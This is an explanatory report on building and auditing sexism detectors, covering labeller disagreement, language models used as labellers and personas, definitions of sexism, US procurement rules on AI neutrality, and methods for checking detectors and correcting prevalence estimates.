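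In EXIST's real data, ties removed 614 of the 3,984 training memes, or 15%. Chaviaras, Lymperaiou and Voulodimos (2026), another team in the competition, also left these memes out of training. Yes-or-no scores therefore exclude many of the most contested memes, and a detector will probably make mistakes more often in use than in testing.

Hiring more labellers of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. A panel of 101 women would almost certainly label the invented text "sexist" by majority vote, while a panel of 101 men would do so only about 2% of the time. A larger panel reduces the effect of chance on the label, so the choice of which group to hire from matters more.

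The gap between 80% and 40% is probably far larger than the usual difference between women and men. If women answered "sexist" 60% of the time and men 55%, the majority label would be "sexist" 65% of the time for three women and 57% for three men. Individual habits could matter more. If three people each answered "sexist" 22% of the time, the average in EXIST's most reluctant group, their majority label would be "sexist" 12% of the time. At 64%, the average in the most willing group, it would be 70%. Builders could correct for such habits if all their labellers labelled some of the same texts, but no two of EXIST's groups of six label the same tweet.

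### Heart rate, eye movements and brain activity

The EXIST 2026 organisers also recorded people's physical responses while they looked at memes and videos, hoping to capture "unconscious responses to sexism". Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze, a watch that measured their heart rate, or a 16-electrode electroencephalography (EEG) headset that recorded electrical activity in the brain. Each session lasted about 45 minutes and covered 100 to 170 items, with a three-second pause between them.

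*Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* describes the meme recordings. Sixteen people in their twenties and thirties took part, eight with eye-tracking and eight with EEG, and each of the 3,984 training memes had at least two viewers. The researchers compared the recordings with the majority labels that EXIST's labellers had already produced.

| Average per meme | Not sexist | Directly sexist | Critical of sexism |
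|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds before responding | 13.7 | 15.8 | 17.6 |
| Fixations (points where the gaze rested) | 40 | 44 | 50 |
| Length of a blink (milliseconds) | 267 | 261 | 263 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but they were small compared with the variation within each column. The standard deviations for response time are between 9 and 12 seconds, so nobody could reliably classify a meme from how long one person looked at it. Heart rate showed no significant effect.

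People looked longest at the memes that criticise sexism, which suggests that a longer look isn't a sign that a meme is sexist. These memes may contain more text or take more working out. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for how complex the memes were, so complexity could also account for the gap between the first two columns.

The EEG results are less clear. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion* reports weaker activity in three frequency bands at the right front of the head when people saw sexist memes. Fasulo and colleagues tested 80 EEG measures, one for each of five frequency bands at 16 electrodes. About four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After they corrected for this, no measure differed significantly between sexist and non-sexist memes, and a test of the measures in combination was not significant either (p = 0.61). They tested only for linear differences,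 so a nonlinear pattern could exist. Their session count is also about twice the other paper's number of EEG recordings, so the two teams may not have analysed the same data.

Recordings might still help a detector. In *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion*, adding all the recordings to a model that used only the memes' content raised its AUC from 0.768 to 0.794. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random sexist meme above a random non-sexist one, so guessing gives 0.5. The gain is modest, and the competition results don't suggest that recordings are necessary. Fasulo and colleagues used none and came first at predicting how labellers divided memes among EXIST's categories of sexism. Chaviaras and colleagues used them and scored lower on all three meme tasks, though the systems differed in many other ways and the team didn't measure what the recordings added. A platform would also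 have no recordings for a new meme unless it first paid people to look at it while wearing the equipment.

Even a strong and reliable reaction would mainly be evidence that something in the meme affected the viewer. People can look longer because they are shocked, amused or trying to read small print. Someone who finds sexism ordinary may hardly react. A job advert that requires ten years of unbroken work could exclude many mothers even if readers show no physical reaction to it.

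The recordings are most relevant under a perception-based definition, but it still seems better to ask the viewer, because that definition depends on her judgement rather than her bodily reaction. A defender of the recordings could answer that people don't always report what they notice, as with the women who said that discrimination affected others but not themselves. But to detect an unreported judgement from a recording, researchers would first have to know which bodily pattern accompanies the judgement that something is sexist, and they can learn that only from people who say what they think.

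*Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion* calls the recordings an "objective signal of perception", but the researchers trained their model to predict the majority labels. When a viewer's reaction conflicts with those labels, they treat the reaction as possible noise. In a detector built this way, the recordings can improve predictions of the labellers' votes but can't show that the labellers were wrong.

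## Using a language model as the labeller

Builders can have a language model label the texts instead of hiring people to do it. The prompt contains the text, a question and usually a definition of sexism. Builders can also add labelled examples, or tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a woman over 45.

Bazaid and Zubiaga tested a language model as the labeller on MuDAS, their dataset of YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects. They told GPT-5.6 Terra that it was an expert annotator, gave it the definition, and asked it to answer only "Yes" or "No". A longer version of the prompt also included 24 comments with their majority labels. They compared GPT-5.6 Terra's answers with those of two Arabic models trained on the human labels, using 1,347 comments kept out of training.

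The prompt gave the model the same definition of sexism that the labellers had received. Under this definition, a comment is sexist if it demeans or discriminates against women, reinforces stereotypes about them, or justifies harming them, whether it concerns women in general or one woman because she is a woman. But the labellers' guidelines also contained examples of eight types of sexism and five types of non-sexist comment. "Her place is in the home" was the example for a type called "dominance", so the labellers already knew the answer for that sentence, while the model had to work it out from the definition.

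GPT-5.6 Terra scored slightly higher in macro-F1 than the better of the two trained models, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.003 to 0.053, so its real advantage could be negligible. The larger difference was that, even with examples in the prompt, it labelled about 25% more comments sexist than the human majority did.

### Changing the definition in the prompt

Bazaid and Zubiaga also tried a gender-neutral definition to find out how much of this came from the wording. It covers demeaning, stereotyping, objectifying or discriminating against anyone because of their gender, and endorsing such treatment. They kept everything else the same and averaged three runs.

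| Definition | Examples in prompt | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-neutral | No | 270 | 71 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Labellers' own | No | 235 | 65 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Gender-neutral | Yes | 238 | 59 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Labellers' own | Yes | 206 | 64 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The labellers' definition cut false positives by about 13% and hardly changed recall. False positives fell by about a quarter on Moroccan comments but did not fall on Saudi ones.

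Under the gender-neutral definition, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged 115 comments that both trained models got right, and 22 of them criticised men. Under the labellers' definition, it wrongly flagged 89 such comments, and only one criticised men. The other errors fell only from 93 to 88, so the new definition mainly reduced the wrong flagging of comments that criticised men.

The model may have labelled the 22 comments about men correctly under a gender-neutral definition of sexism, which, unlike the labellers' definition, covers contempt for men.

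### Religious advice to women

Religious or modesty advice to women made up 35 of the 89 remaining errors, and all three labellers had called most of these comments not sexist. One Egyptian comment tells a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women, not a choice. Another 22 errors were neutral discussions of gender roles, money or law, and 12 were attacks on one particular woman.

One explanation is that the model applies the definition too broadly. It may label a comment sexist because of its topic, such as women's dress or duties, whether or not the comment demeans anyone. The 22 neutral discussions support this explanation. In one, a Saudi commenter says that if a wife is always working and studying, somebody has to help at home, or she will have no time for her husband. The remark about the husband might count as a stereotype, but the comment's main point is that she needs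 help.

The other reading is that the model applied the written definition and the labellers applied local norms. A dress rule that binds only women could count as discrimination against them, and the definition makes no exception for religion. Labellers who grew up with the rule may have seen the comment as ordinary advice. They did label some comments that policed women's modesty as sexist, so they distinguished between comments on the topic. A defender of the labellers can argue that the definition supports this distinction, because shaming a woman for her clothes demeans her in a way that telling a believer what her religion requires does not.

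Bazaid and Zubiaga say that their data can't settle whether the model is biased about religious content or understands gender norms differently from the labellers. There are several reasons for this:

- They coded only errors. If the test set contained 40 pieces of religious advice, the model flagged nearly all of them, but if it contained 400, the model passed most of them.
- The prompt left out the guidelines' examples and borderline cases, so the model and the labellers had different instructions.
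- The model answered in one word and the labellers chose yes or no, so neither gave reasons.
- Only three people judged each comment, all from the same country, which makes it hard to separate local norms from personal opinions.

One test would be to give the model the full guidelines. Another would be to ask people from elsewhere to apply only the written definition. If they also flagged the hijab comment, the second reading would be more likely. The researchers plan a similar test, in which the labellers for each dialect will judge comments from the other two.

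Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the hijab comment is sexist, because that depends on the definition. On a perception-based definition, the labellers' judgement is relevant evidence, though only one of the three was a woman. On a structural definition, a rule that applies only to women could help keep them in a subordinate position even if everyone who lives under it accepts it.

### Which labellers the model agreed with

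GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with some labellers more than others. On the Moroccan comments, it agreed 83% and 85% of the time with the two who called just over half of the comments sexist, and 73% of the time with the third, who called 35% sexist. The better trained model agreed with all three about equally, at 75% to 76%.

Most of the gap in agreement follows from how often each labeller answered "sexist", so it doesn't show that the model shares the two stricter labellers' view of sexism. The model called at least 56% of the Moroccan comments sexist. A labeller who answers "sexist" 35% of the time can agree with it on at most 79% of comments, so 73% is close to the maximum.

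The Saudi comments are better evidence that the model shares one labeller's view more than another's. Two of the labellers called almost the same share of comments sexist, 47% and 46%, yet the model agreed with one on 73% of comments and with the other on 80%. That difference, about 33 of 452 comments, is unlikely to be due to chance. A builder who replaced this team with the model would therefore get labels closer to one member's judgement than to another's, without having chosen between them.

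### Asking the model to predict a split vote

A prompt can also ask for a soft label. In one version, Bazaid and Zubiaga told the model that three Arabic speakers had judged the comment and asked how many had called it sexist. This brought GPT-5.6 Terra slightly closer to the labellers. The average gap between its predicted share of "sexist" votes and the real share fell from 0.23 to 0.20, and its macro-F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.81. Smaller models could fail at the task. Fanar, an Arabic model, answered with a number above three for 958 of the 1,347 comments.

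Although the model's averages were better, it did poorly at predicting which comments people would disagree about. About 31% of the test comments were contested. Marking every comment as contested gives an F1 of 0.47, while GPT-5.6 Terra reached only 0.40. When the researchers ranked comments by how evenly the model predicted the votes would split, the ranking had an AUC of 0.60, the same as for a simple model that only weighs words. A platform that sent the model's uncertain cases to human moderators would therefore miss many of the comments people disagree about.

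Training on soft labels had a similar limitation. It brought the Arabic models closer to the labellers on most contested comments but usually moved them further away on unanimous ones. A model that became less confident about everything would show the same pattern. If it lowered its probability for "sexist" from 1 to 0.8, its error would fall from 0.33 to 0.13 on a comment that two of three labellers called sexist, but rise from 0 to 0.2 on a comment that all three called sexist.

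The researchers also showed GPT-5.6 Terra eight answers from one labeller and asked it to judge new comments as that person would. It predicted individual labellers' answers more accurately than with the ordinary prompt on the Saudi and Egyptian comments, but on the Moroccan comments, where the labellers differed most, its error rate rose from 20.6% to 23.7%. Eight examples may be too few to show what someone considers sexist.

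### Telling the model who it is

Describing a labeller to a language model is cheaper than collecting labels from a real person. *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues, 2025) compares five language models' labels for 7,958 tweets from EXIST with those of the human labellers. Without a persona, all five models agreed more with women than with men. The researchers then added a sex or an age group to the prompt. The table shows the results for GPT-4, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

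| Persona in prompt | Agreement with women | Agreement with men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.365 | 0.325 |
| Female | 0.401 | 0.360 |
| Male | 0.372 | 0.336 |

GPT-4 matched men better when the prompt said it was female than when the prompt said it was male. Age had similarly odd effects. The persona aged 46 or over matched the youngest labellers slightly better than the persona aged 18 to 22 did. Other models changed in other directions, and none came to agree more with men than with women. (The researchers report confidence intervals narrower than 0.001, which seems too narrow for this many tweets, so differences of about 0.01 may be noise.)

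The women in this dataset answered "sexist" 45.9% of the time and the men 45.2%, so even a perfect imitation of the average woman or man would have changed the overall rate very little. A model that gave a very different rate when told it was a man would be imitating a stereotype of men rather than the men in this dataset.

Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy (2025), in *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism*, tested two small models with profiles that combined sex, age and country. They asked for six answers per tweet and correlated the share of yes answers with the human share. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.59 with a neutral prompt that had no profile, 0.56 with the most detailed profile and 0.41 with sex alone. With both models, the neutral prompt also matched women, men and each age group better than any profile designed to imitate that group.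 This comparison somewhat favours the neutral prompt, because it averaged six answers while a profile for one group had only two or three. Llama's overall correlations don't have this problem, since every prompt had six answers.

In their ethics statement, they say that they treat sexism as shaped by individual perceptions, and warn that this could obscure the experiences of vulnerable groups. The risk is greater when a model simulates those perceptions, because a model given the persona of a young woman can label a comment as not sexist without any young woman having read it.

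A third study, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025), used 56 personas that also included ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76% to 75% in English and rose from 75% to 77% in Spanish. With about 350 tweets per language, changes this small could be chance. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell six points in Spanish.

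Mohammadi and colleagues also estimate that demographic characteristics explain about 8% of the variation in people's labels, but they seem to have misread their own regression. They give the variation between tweets as 33.7, between individual labellers as 5.5 and between languages as 0.3. This type of regression also includes an assumed random variation of π²/3, or about 3.3. The first three make up 92.3% of the total, the share the researchers attribute to the tweets. The other 7.7% is the assumed random variation, and demographic characteristics don't enter the calculation. Differences between individual labellers make up about 13% of the total, which is another reason to expect little from a persona that contains only demographic facts.

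All three studies used older models, and a current model may follow a persona more faithfully. But showing GPT-5.6 Terra a labeller's real answers produced mixed results, which suggests that the difficulty hasn't disappeared.

### Debates between simulated experts

Personas can also represent kinds of expertise. In Alajmi and Pergola's system, a small trained model labels the texts it is confident about and passes the rest to six personas: a layperson, a linguist, a psychologist, a lawyer, a gender studies expert and a victim of sexism. Each gives a label and a reason, reads the others' reasons and may change its answer. The model then summarises the debate, and a second model acts as judge. This takes nine calls to a language model for each text.

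The debate raised macro-F1 on EDOS from 0.90 to 0.92 and F1 for the positive class on EXIST from 0.81 to 0.82. Earlier changes to the small model's training had helped more, raising the EDOS score from 0.78 to 0.90 and the EXIST score from 0.76 to 0.81.

The personas' professions seem to matter less than their instructions. Alajmi and Pergola added to the prompt in stages and used a score called ICM to measure how well each persona matched EXIST's labels. Expanding the job title into a detailed description of the expert raised the average score across the six personas from 0.44 to 0.45. Adding a definition of sexism, including EXIST's rule that reports and criticism of sexism count as positive, raised it to 0.57. With the full prompt, the layperson scored 0.60 and the gender studies expert 0.58.

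A persona can still use a different definition. In one published debate, most of the personas called a tweet sexist because it trivialised women's emotions or repeated a stereotype. The lawyer persona disagreed because the tweet showed no discriminatory intent, a criterion close to an attitude-based definition. The judge has to choose between definitions as well as between interpretations of the tweet.

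This may explain why the debate lowered F1 on two of EDOS's detailed categories, from 0.41 to 0.19 or less for "supporting mistreatment of individual women" and from 0.24 to 0.20 or less for support for systemic discrimination. These categories depend on fine distinctions, such as whether a writer is blaming a victim or neutrally describing a risk. Alajmi and Pergola suggest that the trained model had learned how EDOS's labellers made these distinctions, and that the personas introduced other views.

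By contrast, the debate raised F1 from 0.23 to 0.97 for backhanded compliments and from 0.10 to 0.93 for condescending explanations. These scores are surprising because the original labellers were not unanimous on any test text in either category. The two categories have only 32 test texts between them, so the result needs checking on other data.

### Writing training examples from a definition

A language model can also write texts to fit a label. In *Explaining Matters*, researchers gave GPT-4o a sexist comment from one of EDOS's rarest categories, along with the category's definition, and asked for new versions, which kept the original's label. They added these texts to the training data for smaller models to provide more examples of rare kinds of sexism.

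They compared this with a prompt that asked for new versions but left out the definition. Including the definition raised macro-F1 on the eleven detailed categories from 0.56 to 0.60. On whether a text is sexist at all, the score was 0.88 either way. The definitions apparently helped the models distinguish between kinds of sexism but did not help them detect it. That isn't surprising, since the definitions describe categories within sexism and every comment the model rewrote was already sexist.

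Longer definitions can also help in deciding whether something is sexist at all. *Beyond Binary Classification* cites earlier work in which both people and language models detected sexism in videos better with a definition that listed forms such as stereotyping and denial of inequality than with a simple one.

### Ideological neutrality in US government purchasing

If a prompt doesn't define sexism, the model has to rely on whatever idea of it the model acquired in training. US policy now gives developers a reason to consider whether that idea is structural. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements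 into a model's outputs (AGORA, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*).

The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology. *AI Meets DEI* quotes the order's list of concepts under that heading, which includes "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Structural accounts of sexism use concepts closely related to all three. Cudd and Jones have a category for unconscious sexism, Crenshaw's idea of intersectionality covers sex as well as race, and systemic sexism is the counterpart of systemic racism.

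The order covers only what the government buys, and it makes an exception for judgements that the user's prompt asks for. So it doesn't stop anyone from labelling texts with a structural definition, and an agency could do this by putting the definition in its prompt. The order matters more for a model's default answers, because a developer that wants federal contracts might train its model not to call Alabama's height rule sexist unless the user supplies a definition that covers it.

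That default wouldn't be neutral either. A model that has to answer yes or no about the height rule must use some definition of sexism, and it favours one whether it requires a prejudiced official or counts the women the rule excludes. A more neutral model could explain that the answer depends on the definition, but a detector with only two labels can't.

The policy is now in force. The Office of Management and Budget's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies how to apply the order, and they had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules (Digital Policy Alert, *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*). Companies that want contracts must measure and disclose their models' political bias (Washington Examiner, *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*).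 Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets companies evaluate themselves. A company could choose a test with no questions about what counts as sexist.

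## Checking what a finished detector counts as sexist

Suppose a platform wants to buy a detector whose maker says that it follows a structural definition of sexism. A high F1 score shows only that the detector matches its reference labels, which may follow some other definition. The buyer can check in four steps:

1. Compare the stated definition with the reference labels.
2. Count false positives and false negatives separately for each kind of text.
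3. Score the detector against each group of labellers.
4. Test it on texts that people labelled under another definition.

### Comparing the definition with the labels

The simplest check is to draw about 100 texts from the test set, hide their labels, apply the written definition and see how often the answers match the hidden labels. Most randomly chosen texts will be easy to classify, so the buyer should add texts that the definitions classify differently, such as warm compliments, complaints about sexism and insults to men.

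GESIS, a German social science institute, offers a checklist for the documentation of a measure of sexism. It covers whether the researchers explained how sexism should show up in text, tried out their codebook on a sample and justified the level at which they measured it, such as the sentence or the paragraph. GESIS filled it in for *Call me sexist, but* and noted that the researchers never explicitly discussed their choice of level.

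A well-documented dataset can still have labels that don't follow its definition. Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, labelled 867 Facebook comments about a controversy involving the influencer Anna Lewandowska. Her stereotyping category covers generalisations about women as a group. However, her published example is a jibe that a peasant woman can leave the barn, but the barn will never leave her. The Polish noun is feminine, but the stereotype is about country people.

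Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, labelled Gajewska's comments, and an expert decided the cases where they disagreed. In a separate check of 100 comments, the expert's labels matched GPT-5.5's on 79 and Grok's on 73. An error that both models make stays in the data, so a detector trained on these labels partly reproduces how the two models label misogyny.

### Counting errors by kind of text

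*Attention at SemEval-2023 Task 10* describes a detector for EDOS that wrongly flagged 121 of 3,030 non-sexist texts and missed 346 of 970 sexist ones. The paper gives "woman here Opinion discarded" as an example of a miss, but one example can't show whether the detector generally misses dismissive remarks that contain no slur. For that, the buyer needs to know how many such remarks the test set contains and how many the detector flagged. The buyer needs the same counts for compliments, threats, reports of harassment and minimally edited sentences.

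Complaints about sexism need to be counted separately, because a platform that removes them silences people who object to abuse. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* examines this problem with 1,343 tweets about female British MPs in 2022. The researchers collected them around political events and controversies, including a newspaper story alleging that Angela Rayner crossed and uncrossed her legs to distract Boris Johnson. The final labels were "sexist" for 112 tweets, "anti-sexist" (challenging sexism or arguing for equality) for 108, and "neither" for 1,123.

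The researchers asked five small open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B, Flan-T5 XL and Qwen2.5 0.5B) to sort the tweets into these classes. They tried four prompts with increasing amounts of instruction. Mistral had the best macro-F1, 0.54, and its accuracy with the same prompt was 82%. A program that always answered "neither" would have a slightly higher accuracy, 84%, but a macro-F1 of only 0.30. Adding labelled examples to the prompt lowered Mistral's macro-F1 to 0.48 but raised Llama's from 0.33 to 0.41.

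According to the researchers, the models frequently labelled anti-sexist tweets as sexist. In one such tweet, the writer said that Conservatives had resorted to misogynist slurs because a politician terrified them. The models also made the opposite error, such as when one classed the sarcastic "But she is the right gender" as anti-sexist. The researchers don't report how many of the 108 anti-sexist tweets the models labelled as sexist, so the study doesn't show how common this error is. The models are also small and old by now, so a buyer would have to measure the rate for a current one.

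The study's labels would do badly in the first step of the procedure. Only one person labelled each of 833 tweets. Three experts labelled each of the other 510. When they disagreed, the minority vote decided the final label, so a model that agreed with two of the three got no credit.

Sending uncertain cases to a human moderator might not catch many of these errors. The researchers found that models were often highly confident when they misclassified anti-sexist tweets. Mistral's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about its own output, was also nearly the same whether the labellers agreed on a tweet (1.24) or disagreed (1.25).

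### "Men are trash" and "women are trash"

Swapping the sexes in a text is a quick way to check whether a detector treats men and women alike, though people disagree about whether it should.

Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, held workshops where 18 people, including five online moderators and four experts on online abuse, discussed an imaginary phone keyboard that warns people when they are typing something toxic. Some of the moderators and experts objected to flagging "men are trash" and "women are trash" in the same way, since that would ignore what one expert called "centuries of misogyny". On this view, the two sentences differ because "women are trash" adds to a long history of treating women as inferior, and men have no comparable history.

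Warner and colleagues don't report anyone defending equal treatment, but Meta has defended it. The Oversight Board's *Violence against women* (2023), a ruling by the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes a rule that protected men as well as women from expressions of contempt. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2019 that a policy recognising differences in power between groups would be hard to enforce. This is a serious objection, because moderators often have only seconds for each post and would have to decide who holds power in societies they may know little about. Equal treatment can also be defended on moral grounds, because "Men are trash" insults every man for his sex, including men who have no power over anybody.

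Critics reply that an equal rule can have unequal effects. For *Men Are Scum*, Nurik (2019) interviewed 13 people, mostly women. Many came from a movement protesting Facebook's removal of posts like "men are scum". She argues that Facebook censored women while leaving up much of the abuse they received. Her interviews are good evidence of how the removals affected these women, but because she recruited through the movement, they can't show whether Facebook removed women's posts more often than men's.

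The Oversight Board's ruling concerns two Instagram posts from Sweden. In the first, a woman described a violent relationship, and the caption said that men "murder, rape and abuse women". A classifier flagged the post, and two reviewers examined it seven times between them, finding a violation each time. Meta restored it only after the Board took up the case. In the second post, a woman called herself a man-hater but added that she didn't hate all men. The Board decided Meta should restore both, though some members thought the posts broke the rule.

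The majority held that neither post, read as a whole, expressed contempt for all men, and it did not reject equal protection for men. Some of the harm that critics blame on equal treatment therefore seems to come from reading sentences out of context, and a platform could reduce that harm while keeping a rule that protects men and women equally.

Context doesn't help classify a post that says only "Men are trash". A detector that follows a symmetrical definition should score it about the same as "Women are trash", and one that follows a structural definition should score it much lower. If the platform's new detector gives both sentences a score of 0.9, its maker's claim that it follows a structural definition is probably false.

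### Scoring the detector against each group

The usual scores don't show whose judgement a detector follows. Even EXIST's soft evaluation, described in *AI-UPV at EXIST 2023* (2023), compares the detector's probabilities with the vote shares of all the labellers together.

A better test uses only texts on which the two groups' majorities differ. Suppose that only the women's majority called 100 texts sexist, and only the men's majority called another 60 sexist. The detector flags 70 of the 100 and 42 of the 60, which is 70% of each set, so it doesn't favour either group's judgement. Its labels still match the women's on 88 texts and the men's on only 72, because the women called more of these texts sexist. The buyer should therefore compare the two flagging rates instead of the number of matches.

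This test needs several labellers from each group. EDOS has no male labellers, and MuDAS has only one female labeller per dialect, so comparing a detector with "women" on MuDAS's Moroccan comments would measure its agreement with one person.

### Testing on data with another definition

Gajewska also tested how well detectors of general harm recognise misogyny. She trained two Polish language models, BERT and HerBERT, on posts from BAN-PL, a dataset built from content that moderators had removed from the site Wykop.pl. The table shows their macro-F1 on new posts from BAN-PL and on the comments in her own dataset. It then shows the scores of models trained on her dataset.

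| Model | Trained and tested on general harm | Trained on general harm, tested on misogyny | Trained and tested on misogyny |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.875 | 0.568 | 0.753 |
| HerBERT | 0.830 | 0.507 | 0.760 |

The two models made opposite kinds of errors when applied to misogyny. If the 174 test comments have the same mix as the full dataset, Gajewska's scores imply that BERT missed about 48 of 84 misogynistic or stereotyping comments and wrongly flagged about 25 of 90 neutral ones, while HerBERT missed about 23 and wrongly flagged about 60.

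Transfers don't always go this badly. HerBERT-Guard, a version of HerBERT trained on safety data, scored 0.749 on the general posts and 0.686 on misogyny. Dutta and colleagues' review of the field covers two other results. In a replication by Arango and colleagues, leading methods did much worse across several datasets. In another study, models trained on a Spanish dataset covering many forms of sexism transferred better to Italian.

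A drop in score doesn't measure the effect of the definition alone. Gajewska's two datasets also come from different sites and concern different subjects. The share of sexist texts in a dataset affects the score too. *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) uses three outside test sets in which this share is 73%, 48% and 10%. A detector that caught 90% of sexist texts and wrongly flagged 10% of the others in every set would have an F1 of 0.93 on the first, 0.90 on the second and 0.63 on the third. Buyers should therefore compare recall and the false-positive rate (the share of non-sexist texts flagged) before they compare F1.

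The cleanest way to isolate the definition's effect on a detector's score is to have the same people label the same texts twice, once under each definition. The texts and the detector's output stay fixed, so any systematic change in the score comes from the definition.

### Estimating how common sexism is

Researchers also use detectors to estimate what share of posts are sexist. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 posts, or 3%, are sexist. A detector with 90% recall flags 270 of them. If its false-positive rate is 10%, it also flags 970 of the other 9,700. It flags 1,240 posts in total, so the estimated share is 12.4%, about four times the true share.

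Anyone who knows the two rates can correct for this. If p is the true share, the share that the detector flags is:

flagged share = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

Solving for p gives:

p = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Here that is (0.124 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.03, which is the right answer.

When sexism is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate changes the corrected estimate a lot. Researchers would estimate that 4.2% of posts are sexist if they assumed a false-positive rate of 9%, but 1.8% if they assumed 11%. Even a test set with as many non-sexist texts as EDOS's would leave the false-positive rate uncertain by about one percentage point either way. The error rates can also differ in the posts that researchers want to study, since builders often choose difficult texts for testing.

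The same detector can undercount sexist texts in one collection and overcount them in another. The EDOS detector in *Attention at SemEval-2023 Task 10* flagged 18.6% of a test set in which 24.3% of texts were sexist. With the same error rates, it would flag 5.8% of posts on a site where 3% were sexist.

The corrected figure still depends on the definition behind the labels. Suppose the 10,000 posts include 200 complaints about sexism, and the detector flags 150 of them. Under the definition used so far, those 150 are among the 970 false positives. Another team follows EXIST and counts all 200 complaints as positive, so its labels mark 500 posts as sexist. Measured against those labels, the detector's recall is 420/500, or 84%, and its false-positive rate is 820/9,500, or about 8.6%. With these rates, the same formula gives a corrected figure of 5%.

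Both estimates are correct, and the detector flagged the same posts in both cases. If a newspaper reported that sexism rose from 3% to 5% after the definition changed, it would be reporting a change in the guidelines.

### What labels on single texts leave out

Even perfect labels would describe only the posts that exist. If most women had left an engineering forum because other members ignored or mocked their questions, but no post was sexist under any of the usual guidelines, a detector run on this month's posts would find nothing. The posts also contain no record of indicators like Homan's, such as pay and seats in a legislature.

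Harm can also come from volume. A moderator in Warner's workshops said messages that aren't hateful individually have a much greater impact when many people send them to the same person. A detector that checks each message separately would flag none of them.

A label also doesn't show how many people saw a post. In *Platformed Hate Speech against Women*, de Silva and Parker (2025) argue that platforms amplify such speech and lend it authority by accommodating it. If the 300 sexist posts in the earlier example get 1,000 views each and the other 9,700 get 100 each, sexist posts are 3% of posts but 24% of views. Two sites with the same posts could differ greatly in how much sexism their users see, depending on what each site promotes.

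Research on detection has mostly examined single texts. Dutta and colleagues searched for work from 2012 to 2022 and analysed 45 papers in detail (another passage in their review gives 48). Of these, 32 sorted texts into two classes, 36 used English data and 28 used Twitter data. Social scientists labelled the texts in only two of the papers. The social science literature that Dutta and colleagues mapped covers many more topics, including education, health, law and sexual violence, but contains little on automated detection.

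Part of this divide comes from how they chose the papers. Their software grouped the computer science research into two main topics, hate speech detection and gender bias in language models, and they fully read only the papers on hate speech detection. Some of the work that measures patterns across many texts probably belongs to the other topic.

### Audits of outcomes and counts across a corpus

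An audit of outcomes measures what happens to people instead of what their posts say. A platform could compare women's and men's posts by how often it wrongly removes them and how many people see the ones it leaves up. DSA Observatory (2023) cites evidence that excessive removal disproportionately affects marginalised groups, such as sex workers and Black people. A detector's overall false-positive rate would not reveal this disparity.

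A gap in how women's and men's posts are treated could have an innocent cause, since women and men may write about different subjects. Auditors can test for this by posting the same texts from accounts with randomly assigned female and male names. If the posts under female names reach fewer people or disappear more often, the text can't be the reason.

Such a gap could arise even if the detector treats women and men alike. *Hate speech from women is judged harsher than that from men* (2018) reports on experimental research by Claudia Wilhelm and colleagues. One of the researchers concluded that users might judge counter-speech differently when it comes from a woman. If they do, a platform that reviews whatever users report could remove more comments from women who answer abuse than from men who write the same thing.

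Counts across a whole collection of texts can reveal who is underrepresented. Suppose a year of economic news contains 2,000 quotations from experts, and 400 of them come from women. No single article is sexist for quoting a man, but women supply only 20% of the quotations. If 35% of the available experts are women, the difference needs explaining. Researchers could use the same method to study abuse by counting the insults that male and female politicians of similar prominence receive, including insults like "You're an idiot" that no guidelines would class as sexist.

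Researchers can also look for patterns in women's own accounts. Dutta and colleagues describe work by Melville and colleagues, who used software to group reports from the Everyday Sexism Project, a website where people describe sexism they have experienced. One method produced seven topics and another produced 20, so the number of kinds of sexism found depends partly on the grouping method. The reports come only from people who noticed sexism and chose to write about it.

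Language models can be audited in a similar way. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, measured how likely 16 models were to continue a phrase with different words, which reveals associations that a single answer would not show. For example, they compared the probabilities of "a man" and "a woman" after "The person who has testosterone is". Most models associated these words closely with sex characteristics, and larger models did so more strongly. Some models associated words such as "nonbinary" with those characteristics less strongly than random nouns for nonhuman things.

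Hafner and colleagues interpret the results using the philosopher Judith Butler's theory that language helps construct both gender and sex. Someone who thinks that being a woman means being female would accept the same probabilities and see no bias in many of them. The count of quoted experts can be disputed in a similar way. An editor could say that women's 20% share of quotations should match their 35% share of experts, while a structural theorist could answer that the 35% is itself a result of sexism and compare the 20% with half.
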